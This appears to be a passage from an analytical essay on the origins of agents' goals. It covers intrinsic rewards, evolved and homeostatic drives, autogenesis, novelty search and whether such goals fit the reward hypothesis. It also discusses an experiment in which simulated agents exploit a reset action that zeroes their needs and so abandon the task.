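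Novelty worked badly in the second set, which used Dreamer, a system that learns its own internal description of the world from images. Dreamer's descriptions kept changing slightly as it learned, so familiar places registered as new and the agent could collect its reward without going anywhere. A novelty bonus therefore depends on how the agent classifies what it sees, much as novelty search depends on the behaviour characterisation.

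Mantiuk and colleagues then trained Dreamer agents on intrinsic reward alone in worlds that were either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. Afterwards they tested the agents in new layouts with an ordinary task reward. Novelty and information gain prepared agents best for predictable worlds, and empowerment prepared them best for random ones. Combinations of information gain and empowerment generally did as well as either alone, or better. In a harmless world with randomly moving walls, the agent rewarded for information gain watched the walls and rarely reached the goal.

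Mantiuk and colleagues see this last result as a gap between theory and practice, because information gain should ignore noise that no one can learn to predict. But their measure for Dreamer compared the agent's beliefs about the current state before and after each observation. Seeing where a wall has moved changes those beliefs every time, just as a throw of Belikov's die does. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that measure than against learning progress in general. It also comes from small grid worlds, as they acknowledge, and they have not yet compared their agents with people.

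### Searching for a good set of drives

Metoyer put the evolutionary part of the reward view to a more direct test, by searching for useful drives and then trying them on a new task. The agents lived in small grid worlds with keys, boxes and locked doors. Each candidate reward combined four generic drives: to see a new view, pick something up, put something down, and open or close something. A drive worked like a need that an event could satisfy. The reward for a step was the fall in total need:

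r = V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₊₁), with V(h) = Σ wₖhₖ²

Here hₖ is the strength of need k, which starts each attempt at 0.5, and wₖ is its weight. The search also set how much each event satisfied its need and how quickly the need returned, for a total of twelve numbers. In the reward that the main search selected, putting an object down had a weight of 0.966 and satisfied the need completely. Doing so for the first time in an attempt gave a reward of 0.966 × 0.5² ≈ 0.24. The need never returned, so putting an object down again in the same attempt gave no reward.

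An evolutionary search and a random search each tried 120 candidate rewards on two training tasks, and Metoyer kept one reward from each search. In a third task, the agents had to find a key in a side room and open a locked door. All of them also received the ordinary reward for completing the task. Metoyer had published the planned tests before running the searches, so the tests could not have been chosen to suit the results.

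| Extra reward | Average success rate during training | Runs that solved the new task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Drives from random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Drives from evolutionary search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed drives | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The drives from the evolutionary search helped on a task they had not been selected for, and helped much more than novelty alone. The hand-designed drives had an advantage because Metoyer had specified that only picking up the key and opening the locked door counted. On one of the training tasks, where the hand-designed drives used generic events, they did worse than the drives from the search.

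The evolutionary search did no better than random search on the training tasks. Metoyer suggests that only a few choices mattered, such as whether picking things up increased or reduced reward, and that random guesses were likely to get some of them right. If so, much of the useful design came from choosing the four drives, which wasn't part of the search.

Metoyer then returned to one of the training tasks and gave new agents an extra action that set every need to zero. Using it at the start of an attempt earned a reward of about 0.64, the most the drives could provide in a whole attempt. With this action available, the average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents without drives had averaged 0.286 on the same task.

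Late in training, the agents used the reset on 7.9 per cent of steps, less often than agents acting at random would have. But the reset had already given them almost all the reward that keys and doors could, so their drives no longer directed them towards the task. The shortcut did not exist during the search, so selection had not protected against it. This is consistent with the optimal reward framework, which defines the best reward only for a given range of environments. A drive that served an animal's ancestors may likewise fail when the animal meets something they never encountered.

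### Failures that offset one another

Belikov's 2026 research agenda starts from the observation that each intrinsic reward fails in its own way. Prediction error can trap an agent in front of noise. Empowerment avoids noise but can trap an agent at a switch with many settings, where each action has a clear and different result. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to the appeal of computer games.

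Empowerment can also miss some of an agent's control when it is calculated over only one step. Suppose a lamp lights only if an agent makes two different choices in a row. If the agent picks its first choice at random and forgets it, it can't predict from its second choice whether the lamp will light, so each choice alone carries no information about the result. Together, the two choices determine the result and carry 1 bit. Calculating empowerment over two steps would detect this control, but the calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

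Because the failures differ, Belikov proposes combining rewards so that one makes up for another's weakness. For example, an agent rewarded for learning many distinguishable skills can do this by moving a short way from its starting point in a different direction for each skill. Adding a novelty reward would push it further out. But Belikov doesn't expect any fixed combination to produce open-endedness, because an agent may eventually exhaust it or find a way to exploit it. New challenges would have to keep appearing, for instance through competitors that evolve alongside the agent.

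Belikov also proposes a remedy that leaves the reward unchanged. People who love computer games still stop to eat because they need energy, and Belikov would give artificial agents a limited supply of energy too. As an agent's energy ran down, its movements would become weaker and less predictable, so it would have less control over what happened next and its empowerment would fall. An agent rewarded for empowerment would then have a reason to leave its toy and look for food, even though food itself earned no reward. Belikov has not yet reported any results. The planned experiment includes a comparison in which energy has no effect on movement, since an agent might also chase prey for reasons unrelated to its energy.

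## The view that an agent's goals come from keeping itself in existence

On the third view of where motivation comes from, an agent's goals begin in the work it does to stay in existence, and neither a reward nor an evolutionary process can replace that work. Hamidi and Deacon reach this view by asking where rewards come from, and then asking the same about each answer. The view separates animals, which need energy to stay alive, from the agents in Belikov's planned experiment, which would need it only because a designer made their movements weaken without it.

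### From rewards to setpoints

In standard reinforcement learning an engineer supplies the reward. For animals, one answer starts from homeostasis, the body's regulation of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar. Each quantity has a setpoint, the value to which the body tends to return it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's drive as its distance from these setpoints:

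D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m), summed over i = 1, …, N

Here H is the state of the body, hᵢ is the present value of quantity i, hᵢ* is its setpoint and N is the number of quantities. The constants m and n determine how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its setpoints. If an outcome changes the body by an amount K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose the only quantity is stored energy, h, with a setpoint of 10. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is (10 − h)². An animal starts at h = 4 and eats three identical meals, each adding 3.

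| Meal | Energy before and after | Drive before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 → 7 | 36 → 9 | 27 |
| Second | 7 → 10 | 9 → 0 | 9 |
| Third | 10 → 13 | 0 → 9 | −9 |

The same meal is worth most to the animal when it is hungriest, and becomes a punishment once it is full.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the setpoints over time, provided that it discounts the future. In a version with separate time steps, the algebra is short:

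discounted sum of rewards = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) × [D(H₁) + γD(H₂) + γ²D(H₃) + …]

The animal cannot change its starting drive, D(H₀), so it can increase the total only by reducing its later drives. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the first drive minus the last, whatever happens in between. Suppose two animals' energy levels start at 7 and end at 10. One eats at once, while the other first lets its energy fall to 1. Without discounting, both earn 9, because the second animal loses 72 and then gains 81. If γ is 0.9, the first still earns 9, but the second earns only −72 + 0.9 × 81 = 0.9. Discounting here gives the animal a reason to eat before it is starving, although Lehman and colleagues criticised discounting for hiding distant consequences.

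The theory also explains how animals prepare for needs that have not yet arisen. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a signal before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the signal came without an injection, the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents rewarded for reducing their drive learned the same response.

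This kind of reward can still encourage harmful or useless behavior. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates a food's effect on the body partly from its taste. Very tasty food could then earn more reward than its effect justifies and lead to overeating. Metoyer's agents, whose rewards had the same form, similarly learned to reset their needs without doing anything useful.

### What evolution takes for granted

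The formula turns setpoints into rewards, but it does not explain why the setpoint is 10. For an animal, the obvious explanation is that ancestors whose bodies kept to a worse temperature left fewer offspring. Hamidi and Deacon accept this evolutionary explanation but argue that it only raises the same question at a more basic level, because natural selection needs something to select.

Selection requires things that last long enough for their differences to matter and make copies that inherit those differences. Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, follow the biologist John Maynard Smith in stressing that these things must also multiply, producing more variants than can survive, which takes metabolic work. If every bacterium in a pond left exactly one surviving descendant, each type would keep its share of the population and selection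 would have no effect. Selection can therefore explain how organisms got better at maintaining and copying themselves, but not how the first things able to do so came about.

The argument that a reward cannot be the origin of an agent's goals also applies to the open-ended search that Hamidi and Deacon favour. Niching, coevolution and minimal criteria all describe what happens in populations of things that already survive and reproduce. In novelty search, the computer stores and copies the candidates, and a maze robot does nothing to keep its own controller in existence. So selection for novelty may shape an agent's goals, but it cannot be their origin.

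A common way to end the regress is to suppose that life began with a molecule that could copy itself, such as RNA. Hamidi and Deacon object that this makes the origin of life a single lucky accident, and that a molecule carries no information unless something can read it.

An explanation can be good even if it takes something for granted. Biologists can explain the shape of a finch's beak by selection without explaining the first cell. Hamidi and Deacon say they find nothing wrong with evolutionary theory, and their regress argument is an objection only to the claim that goals originate in reward or evolution.

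### Borrowed norms

Explaining where goals come from requires a test for when a goal belongs to the thing that pursues it. Hamidi and Deacon rely on three conditions set out in *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde.

The first is individuality, which means that an agent marks itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by building its own membrane. By contrast, a desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them.

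The second is asymmetry of action, which means that the agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment interact. A person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move through the air in much the same way, but the diver started the descent by jumping.

The third condition is that the agent acts according to norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from itself. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, but a bacterium can fail to find food. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to several cases, including these four:

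| Case | Individual? | Source of the action? | Own norms? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

We judge agency in particular interactions. A person is an agent when she walks across the room, even if her tremor is not something she does.

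Barandiaran and colleagues then describe a kind of system that could meet all three conditions, a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network also adjusts how it interacts with the environment in ways that help keep it going. Norms follow from this dependence. If the network needs sugar to continue, a shortage of sugar is bad for it whether or not anyone observes it.

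The can-collecting robot has no such stake in cans. By the standard its reward function sets, it fails if it collects none, but the failure matters only to the people who wanted a tidy office. Hamidi and Deacon therefore call the normativity of such an agent "borrowed, not generated". In their view, a designed reward for curiosity or empowerment does not solve the problem. A homeostatic reward written by a programmer would also be borrowed, since the programmer chose the setpoint. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that someone else has fixed.

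### Two processes that would each run out

To stop the regress, Hamidi and Deacon need something that maintains itself without having evolved to do so. Many physical patterns form and persist without a designer. A candle flame keeps its shape for hours because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. But the flame burns up this wax and does nothing to preserve the supply, so it eventually goes out. Similarly, the regular cells of circulating liquid that form in a pan of heated oil speed up the loss of the heat difference that drives them.

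Deacon's theory of autogenesis describes how two processes of this self-exhausting kind could keep each other from running out. His model, the autogen, is a hypothetical structure that resembles a simple virus but needs no host cell. Deacon and García-Valdecasas explain how it would work:

1. Molecule A speeds up the formation of molecule B from raw materials nearby, and B speeds up the formation of A. This is reciprocal catalysis. It accelerates as A and B accumulate, but by itself it would use up the raw materials, and the two catalysts would drift apart.
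2. The reaction also releases a by-product whose molecules lock together into a shell, much as a crystal grows. This is self-assembly. By itself it would slow to a halt as it used up the loose shell molecules around it.
3. Catalysis keeps replacing the shell molecules, so shells grow best where catalysis is fastest and are likely to close around the catalysts. A closed shell holds the catalysts together and shuts out raw materials, which stops the reaction before it exhausts the supply.
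4. If the shell breaks where raw materials are available, catalysis starts again and produces new shell molecules until the structure closes. If the contents have spread out enough, two autogens may form instead of one.

A broken autogen, unlike a candle that has gone out, can restore itself, even if new molecules replace all the old ones. The relationship between its two processes lasts. Hamidi and Deacon argue that this relationship is the first thing life could inherit, and that molecules such as DNA later came to record it. On this account, the system that reads genetic information came before the molecule that stores it. They also regard the autogen as a minimal agent, because it can succeed or fail at persisting and no designer set that standard.

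García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, say that the model offers a proof of principle because it is detailed enough to build. The description shows that the idea is coherent, but calling it a proof of principle claims a little too much, because only an experiment could show that real shells would close before the catalysts drifted away.

It is also doubtful that an autogen acts. Deacon and García-Valdecasas distinguish terminal processes, such as sugar dissolving in tea, from target-directed ones, which do work to bring about a state that would not otherwise arise. Yet they list a closed shell among the terminal states of shell growth, and they describe a sealed autogen as relatively inert. A sceptic could say that the autogen, like the sugar, changes until it stops. Deacon and García-Valdecasas can answer that the autogen, unlike dissolved sugar, stops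 in a state from which it can start again. But a sealed autogen does not look for raw materials or move away from danger, so it meets the asymmetry condition much less clearly than a swimming bacterium does.

### Autopoiesis

The idea that living things produce themselves is older than the autogen. In the early 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word autopoiesis, or self-production, for a network of processes that keeps making its own components. Their smallest example was a cell, whose reactions build a membrane that holds those reactions together.

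Maturana and Varela did not think that this gave cells purposes. They called living systems "purposeless" machines and held that aims exist only in an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind, and argued in a posthumous article with Andreas Weber that purpose is intrinsic to life. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, prefers Deacon's theory and makes three objections to autopoiesis and its successors:

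- Some chemical reactions in which molecules speed up their own production fit the definition, although they have no purposes.
- The theories do not identify who or what benefits from the activity.
- They do not explain how a self-organising system avoids exhausting the conditions it needs, as the flame does.

The first objection is weak against the original theory, because Maturana and Varela required a boundary and doubted that anything smaller than a cell would qualify. The third is better, because it concerns something that autopoiesis mostly assumes and autogenesis is meant to explain. Hamidi and Deacon are more conciliatory, saying that autogenesis can be read as extending this tradition and that its main addition is an account of how self-maintenance becomes heritable.

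### From chemistry to curiosity

Even if autogens are possible, a large gap remains between them and curious animals. Hamidi and Deacon hope to close part of it with selection among patterns of brain activity within a lifetime. They suggest that two self-exhausting processes, possibly metabolism and neural signalling, might restrain each other in a nervous system as such processes do in the autogen. But they acknowledge that they have not shown how this would start selection in a brain. They also say that their minimal notion of agency does not explain the step to many-celled animals, and claim only that any full theory of agency will need this notion.

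Theories based on bodily needs have particular trouble explaining curiosity. Self-maintenance clearly gives an animal a reason to eat, but it is less clear what need a bumblebee meets by rolling a ball. Psychologists raised much the same problem against Hull. Adding a setpoint for stimulation to Keramati and Gutkin's formula would describe curiosity without explaining it. Hamidi and Deacon appeal instead to the search for variety, which they count as one of the two engines of adaptation. A thing that maintains and copies itself makes such a search possible, and the search may then produce curious animals. On this account, self-maintenance explains how there can be goals at all, but evolution is needed to explain why some animals are curious.

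### Simulated animals with something to lose

A simulation can test how goals change in creatures that have to stay alive, but not where such creatures come from. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) built a world 20 metres square for simulated animals called Ents. Everything an Ent does uses energy. If it finds no food, it uses up its fat and then the rest of its body, and dies when too little is left. Two Ents that touch can produce offspring if at least one is in a reproductive state.

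The Ents learn by reinforcement learning, but their rewards can change. Each Ent inherits from its mother a set of numbers that determine how rewarding different things are, along with an expectation of how much reward each will bring. It adjusts both through experience and passes on the new versions. Bailey set no explicit measure of fitness, so success means only that a population survives. In the experiments, the population gave up a harmful behaviour that was rewarded at first, did more of a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new objects.

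Bailey had two reservations about novelty search. It might lead agents to abandon behaviour that kept them alive in favour of something newer. The modeller would also still be deciding how the agents should spend their time, by telling them to explore.

The second reservation partly applies to Bailey's own model. Ents can starve, so failure has consequences for them that it does not have for the can-collecting robot. But Bailey chose the kinds of reward and the rule for updating them, and built in the Ents' abilities to digest, grow and reproduce instead of deriving them from simpler processes. The Ents also learn collectively, so the individual that starves may not be the one that learns. The simulation shows that a population can revise its goals without an outside measure of success, once a designer has given its members bodies that need maintaining.

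### Whether origin decides ownership

Hamidi and Deacon say that an agent that inherits its reward function from an engineer can hardly have agency of its own. Taken literally, this would rule out too much, since a bacterium also inherits its need for sugar from its parent cell. If an inherited norm couldn't be an organism's own, no living thing after the first would have norms of its own.

Barandiaran and colleagues take a more plausible position. They allow that some norms, such as social ones, come from outside the individual and become its own if it internalises them, acts on them, and is affected by whether it succeeds. For example, a woman who learned from her parents to keep promises may now feel ashamed of breaking one that nobody else remembers. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, similarly ground norms in how a system maintains itself, whereas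 most philosophers working on the question appeal to what evolution selected the system's parts to do.

If an agent's ownership of its norms depends on its present organisation, the regress gives Hamidi and Deacon less support than they need. Tracing norms back to the first self-maintaining chemistry would explain how they began, but we can tell that a bacterium has norms without knowing that history. On this view, the robot's norm is not its own because the robot does not presently depend on cans, which would still be true if its reward function had evolved. Nor would the fact that an engineer wrote a norm prevent a machine from making it its own.

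### Software that does not maintain itself

Current software mostly fails this test. A chess program that loses every game does not decay as a result, and people supply the electricity and repair the computer whether it wins or loses. The test concerns only whether the goal of winning is the program's own. Failing it does not limit how well the program can play, because a goal that comes from people can still guide very capable behaviour.

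The Darwin Gödel Machine comes somewhat closer, since its agents must remain able to edit their own code. But the surrounding system stores them and selects which to copy. Unlike a bacterium, which falls apart when it stops working, an archived agent can do nothing for years and remain unchanged.

Supporters of the self-maintenance view disagree about whether software could qualify as an agent. Hamidi and Deacon require an agent to have a body and to work against its own physical decay, so a program could qualify only as part of a machine that obtained its own energy and repaired itself. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. They suggest that a network of habits could have its own norms because it also has to sustain itself. A smoker's habit, for instance, lasts only as long as the smoker keeps acting on it, and it can persist even while it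 harms the body. By analogy, a pattern of activity in software might qualify if it would disappear unless it sustained itself. The self-copying programs in Tierra met part of this requirement, but Ray's virtual computer kept them running and they did not need to rebuild themselves.

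## Is the search for novelty reward maximisation under another name?

Hamidi and Deacon present the search for novelty as an alternative to maximising a reward. An obvious objection is that the novelty score is a single number, and selection favours the candidates with the highest scores. An algorithm that breeds from the most novel robots seems to maximise novelty just as another algorithm might maximise speed. A programmer could even turn the score into a reinforcement learning reward by giving each robot zero until its last step and then the full score.

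### Training on the novelty score

In 2018, Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did something very close to this. They used evolution strategies, a method that improves a neural network by testing many slightly altered copies of it and moving its connection strengths towards those of the copies that scored best:

new θ = θ + α × (1/(nσ)) × Σ f(θ + σεᵢ) × εᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, n

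Here θ is the network's list of connection strengths, εᵢ is the random change in copy i, σ sets the size of the changes, n is the number of copies, and α sets how far each update moves θ. The score f is normally the total reward that a copy earns in one trial. Conti and colleagues replaced that reward with the novelty score and kept the rest of the formula the same.

They first tried this on a simulated humanoid that had to learn to walk, using its final position as the behaviour characterisation. Networks trained only on novelty learned to walk consistently, although networks trained on the task reward earned more of it. The researchers then placed a three-sided enclosure just in front of the starting point and rewarded forward distance. With ordinary training, the humanoid walked into the enclosure and stayed there in all ten runs. Training on novelty avoided the trap but made slow progress.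 The best results came from a version that gave novelty more weight whenever the task reward stopped improving.

Conti and colleagues compared training on novelty alone with training on the game score in 12 Atari games. Novelty training produced a higher median game score in two games, a lower one in nine, and the same score of zero in one. In Seaquest, networks trained on the game score dived to the bottom, shot fish and never surfaced for air, because surfacing means giving up points for a while. Networks trained on novelty learned to surface in all five runs. The researchers still used the game score to choose which network to keep, taking the one that had scored highest during training.

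A training method built for rewards also works on novelty scores. Training on novelty produced different behaviour from training on the task reward, so novelty is not just the task reward. But the objection still holds if novelty is any kind of reward.

The novelty score differs from an ordinary reward because it falls as a behaviour becomes familiar. In these experiments five networks also shared one archive, so each network's score depended on where the other four had been. The score's dependence on the past and its dependence on the other networks cause different problems for the claim that novelty is a reward.

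### Paying only the first to arrive

In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022) wanted novel behaviour to emerge from rewards, without a novelty score. Their method, Sugar Search, needs no archive or comparison with neighbours. It scatters pieces of "sugar" at random over a maze. A robot's fitness is the number of pieces it collects, and each piece counts only for the first robot to reach it.

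They tested it on copies of Lehman and Stanley's medium and hard mazes and on a "super-hard" maze that combined the two. The table gives the number of runs, out of 50, in which a robot reached the goal.

| Maze | Selection for closeness to the goal | Novelty search | Sugar Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Hard | 0 | 23 | 35 |
| Super-hard | 0 | 14 | 24 |

Novelty search did much worse on the hard maze in this comparison than in the original experiments, where it succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Herel and colleagues replaced NEAT with a simpler network and a simpler way of mutating it, so the table doesn't show that Sugar Search would beat the original version of novelty search. Sugar Search also had more information, because it rewarded new places all along a robot's route, whereas novelty search scored only the place where the robot stopped.

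Herel and colleagues conclude that the environment can reward individuals for being different, as they think it does in nature. That seems right, but their rule still contains a definition of novelty. They found that more sugar gave faster results, and that a piece on every pixel worked best. At that density, a robot's fitness is the number of places it reached before any other robot. The missing sugar also partly replaces the archive, since a gap marks a place where another robot has been.

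Sugar Search therefore supports the objection in one respect. Each robot gets an ordinary-looking reward of 1 or 0 for an event in its world, and this produces varied behaviour. But if two robots take the same route, the first collects all the sugar and the second collects none. The robots' sensors detect obstacles and the direction of the goal but not sugar, so the two robots could have the same sensor readings, take the same actions and still end up with different total rewards.

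### What a goal must be like to be a reward

To settle whether a taste for novelty can be a reward, one needs to know which goals can be rewards at all. Bowling and colleagues answer this with their Markov Reward Theorem. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preferences also rank lotteries, such as an even chance of one history or another. Five axioms say what these preferences must be like:

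1. **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer an even chance of an apple or chocolate to an even chance of a banana or chocolate.
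4. **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends only on t.

The preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if each step t has a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that

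u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

and the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected value of u. The empty history has a value of 0. The discount here can differ from step to step, which lets one formula cover tasks that go on forever and tasks that end, since a final step can have a discount of 0.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They are enough to give every history a value, u(h), whose expectation agrees with the preferences. They also allow a scalar reward of a sort, because the agent could be rewarded at each step with the increase in u. But that reward might depend on everything the agent had seen and done, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

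The fifth axiom removes this dependence on the past. Under it, putting a step t in front of both a history h and the empty history multiplies the difference in u between them by γ(t), so u(t followed by h) − u(t) = γ(t) × u(h). Calling u(t) the reward for t gives the formula above.

### A taste for variety

A simple taste for variety breaks the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot acts twice, each time going left (L) or right (R), and sees the same thing before each choice. It likes variety, so it prefers LR to LL, and RL to RR. If a Markov reward could represent these preferences, the four histories would have these values:

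- u(LL) = r(L) + γ(L) × r(L)
- u(LR) = r(L) + γ(L) × r(R)
- u(RL) = r(R) + γ(R) × r(L)
- u(RR) = r(R) + γ(R) × r(R)

The first two lines differ only in their last term, as do the last two. If γ(L) and γ(R) are both above zero, LR beats LL only if r(R) is greater than r(L), and RL beats RR only if r(L) is greater than r(R), which is a contradiction. If either discount is zero, the robot is indifferent between two histories when it is supposed to prefer one. So no fixed Markov reward can express these preferences.

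Letting the robot observe its previous action fixes this. Going right after going left and going right after going right are then different steps, so they can have different rewards. A reward of 1 for any action that differs from the previous one, and 0 otherwise, gives LR and RL a value of γ and LL and RR a value of 0. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar conflict, in which an agent should take opposite actions in two states. They report that one of them, David Abel, had shown with other colleagues in 2022 that a suitable addition to the state resolves it. The simulated bird that earned a reward for unfamiliar actions needed the same fix.

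An agent can easily remember one action, but to prefer actions it has never taken, it needs a record that grows throughout its life. Bowling and colleagues assume a finite set of possible observations, which cannot represent an ever-growing record, though they suspect that their results extend to countably infinite sets.

A related problem arises when the goal concerns how an agent divides its time. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies such goals, including pure exploration, and shows that no reward that stays fixed over time can express them. Suppose an agent should spend half its time in each of two rooms, A and B. If it spends a share p of its time in room A, a fixed reward gives it an average of p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B). That average is highest when p is 0 or 1, unless the two rewards are equal, in which case every division of time is equally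 good. Under a fixed reward, an even split can therefore be one of the best choices but never the only one. A reward that changes over time could make it the only one, for example by always giving a higher reward in the room that the agent has visited less.

The objection therefore succeeds for an individual with memory, whose taste for variety can be expressed as a reward as long as the observation contains enough of its past. But this somewhat weakens the reward hypothesis. If the observation may contain the whole past, any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms can be expressed as a reward, and the fifth axiom no longer excludes anything.

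### When the score depends on others

A robot's novelty score cannot be computed from its own observations and actions, even if its past is added to those observations. Suppose a maze robot turns left at the first junction and stops in a corner. It gets a high score if it is the first to stop there and a low score if fifty others already have. Its observations and actions are identical in both cases, so no function of them can return both scores. The same is true of Sugar Search and of a single-network version of Conti and colleagues' method, because that network's score depends on what its ancestors did.

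If each robot received a copy of the archive at birth, and the score used only the archive, stopping far from all the archived points would be an ordinary task with an ordinary reward. Novelty search doesn't give robots the archive, and in its usual form the score also depends on the rest of the current generation. If every other robot goes left, a robot does best by going right, and vice versa. The best policy for one robot therefore depends on the policies of the others, so this is a game among robots rather than a fixed task that one of them could solve.

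In a second version of Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the preferences belong to a designer, who sends the agent its reward and may see more than the agent does. The agent may therefore be unable to compute the reward from what it observes. The novelty score fits this version better, since the search algorithm has access to the archive and to every robot's behaviour. But the preference for new behaviour is then a preference over what the whole population has done, so if anything maximises novelty here, it is the search process and not the individual robot.

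It is doubtful that even the search maximises novelty in the reward hypothesis's sense, which concerns the sum of rewards over time. Suppose the archive contains only the point (0,0), the score is the distance to the nearest archived point, and the search can add two of the three candidates (10,0), (9,2) and (9,−2), one after the other. Selection takes the most novel candidate first, which gives 10 for (10,0) and then 2.2 for either of the others, a total of 12.2. Starting with (9,2) gives 9.2 and then 4 for (9,−2), a total of 13.2. A maximiser of total novelty would accept the lower first score to get the higher total, but novelty search has no means of doing that.

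Reinforcement learners often fail to reach the maximum total reward too, so falling short of a maximum doesn't by itself stop novelty search from counting as reward maximisation. But a reinforcement learner normally trains on an estimate of later rewards, whereas the novelty score contains no term for later novelty. Novelty search resembles a learner with a discount factor of 0, which always takes the largest immediate reward. Each new entry in the archive changes the scores, and Conti and colleagues say that the method has "no true convergence point".

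The objection is right that novelty search moves towards higher values of a number. It does this one generation at a time, and its own progress keeps changing which behaviours score highly. This can be called "reward maximisation" only if the phrase no longer implies that some individual receives the reward, or that the process aims at the largest sum of rewards.

### Grass and grasshoppers

Hamidi and Deacon argue that a scalar reward cannot represent the goals of living things, because those goals violate two of the axioms, Completeness and Independence. Their argument does not rely on the details of the algorithm.

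Hamidi and Deacon base their argument about Completeness on niches. Grass and grasshoppers differ in their bodies, needs and ways of living, and there is no fact about which is better. Evolution keeps producing more such forms, none of which outranks the rest. They conclude that an adaptive agent's terminal goal, to persist and replicate, is a satisficing criterion that allows no complete ordering.

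A pass-or-fail criterion does give a complete ordering, so this conclusion doesn't follow. If a bacterium replicates in one possible life and dies first in another, the first life is better. If it replicates in both, or in neither, the two lives are equally good. Every pair of lives can be ranked this way, although there are only two levels. A reward of 1 for the first replication, and nothing for later ones, represents this ordering exactly, and its expected value is the chance of replicating. An organism may search by satisficing and still have a goal that gives a complete ordering.

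Hamidi and Deacon seem to treat many equally acceptable options as options that nobody can compare. Bowling and colleagues separate these cases, pointing out that someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana does have a view about how they compare. If a woman is indifferent between two jobs, for example, an extra £100 a year for one should lead her to choose it. If she cannot compare them, perhaps because one is near her parents and the other is the work she trained for, she may remain undecided even with the extra £100.

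The niches themselves cannot be ranked, which is a better example of incomparability. But the axiom is about the preferences of whoever has the goal, and nobody has preferences between being grass and being a grasshopper. Grass doesn't face that choice, and neither does evolution, which Hamidi and Deacon themselves say has no purposes. Similarly, we can't tell whether a chess champion or a champion swimmer has incomplete goals from the fact that there is no ranking between them.

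Hamidi and Deacon could reply that they are "not contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms". They use the axioms to describe a different kind of goal-directedness, one that belongs to the open-ended process and that the hypothesis was never meant to cover. This is consistent, but it means that the niches cannot be a counterexample to the hypothesis. To argue from the lack of a ranking that scalar reward cannot capture some goals, one must first show that the process has a goal and not just a direction.

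### Preferences with gaps

Some individuals may still have incomplete preferences, as the woman with two job offers seems to. Economists took this possibility seriously long before the reward hypothesis. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people who cannot compare every pair of options. Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, because he found it hard to accept even as a standard for ideal reasoning. He later published a correction (Aumann, 1964) because one of his theorems was false as stated and needed stronger conditions, such as preferences defined by a finite number of linear functions.

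The decision theorist Robert Nau explains that if one drops completeness from a standard set of axioms, a set of expected utilities represents the preferences instead of a single one. The woman might have one utility that gives more weight to her parents and another that gives more weight to her training. She prefers one job to the other only when it scores higher on every utility in the set. A goal of this kind would need several rewards that are not added together, so it would be a real exception to the reward hypothesis.

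Those who defend completeness answer that such a person can be exploited by what philosophers and economists call a money pump. Suppose she holds the job near her parents with the extra £100. Someone offers to swap it for the other job, and she agrees, since she does not prefer the one she has. Then someone offers her the first job back without the £100, and she agrees again for the same reason. She now has an option she considers strictly worse than the one she started with.

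One reply is that the gap in her preferences harms her only if somebody actually offers her that series of swaps. The other is that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. She would then take the second job and refuse to go back.

Her choices depend on the order of the offers, which a complete ranking of the jobs alone wouldn't explain. A defender of completeness may say that her refusal looks like a preference for the second job, but if she had started with the second job plus £100, the same rule could have led her to swap it for the first and then refuse to return. The rule also requires her to remember what she gave up, so the past again has to be part of what the agent observes.

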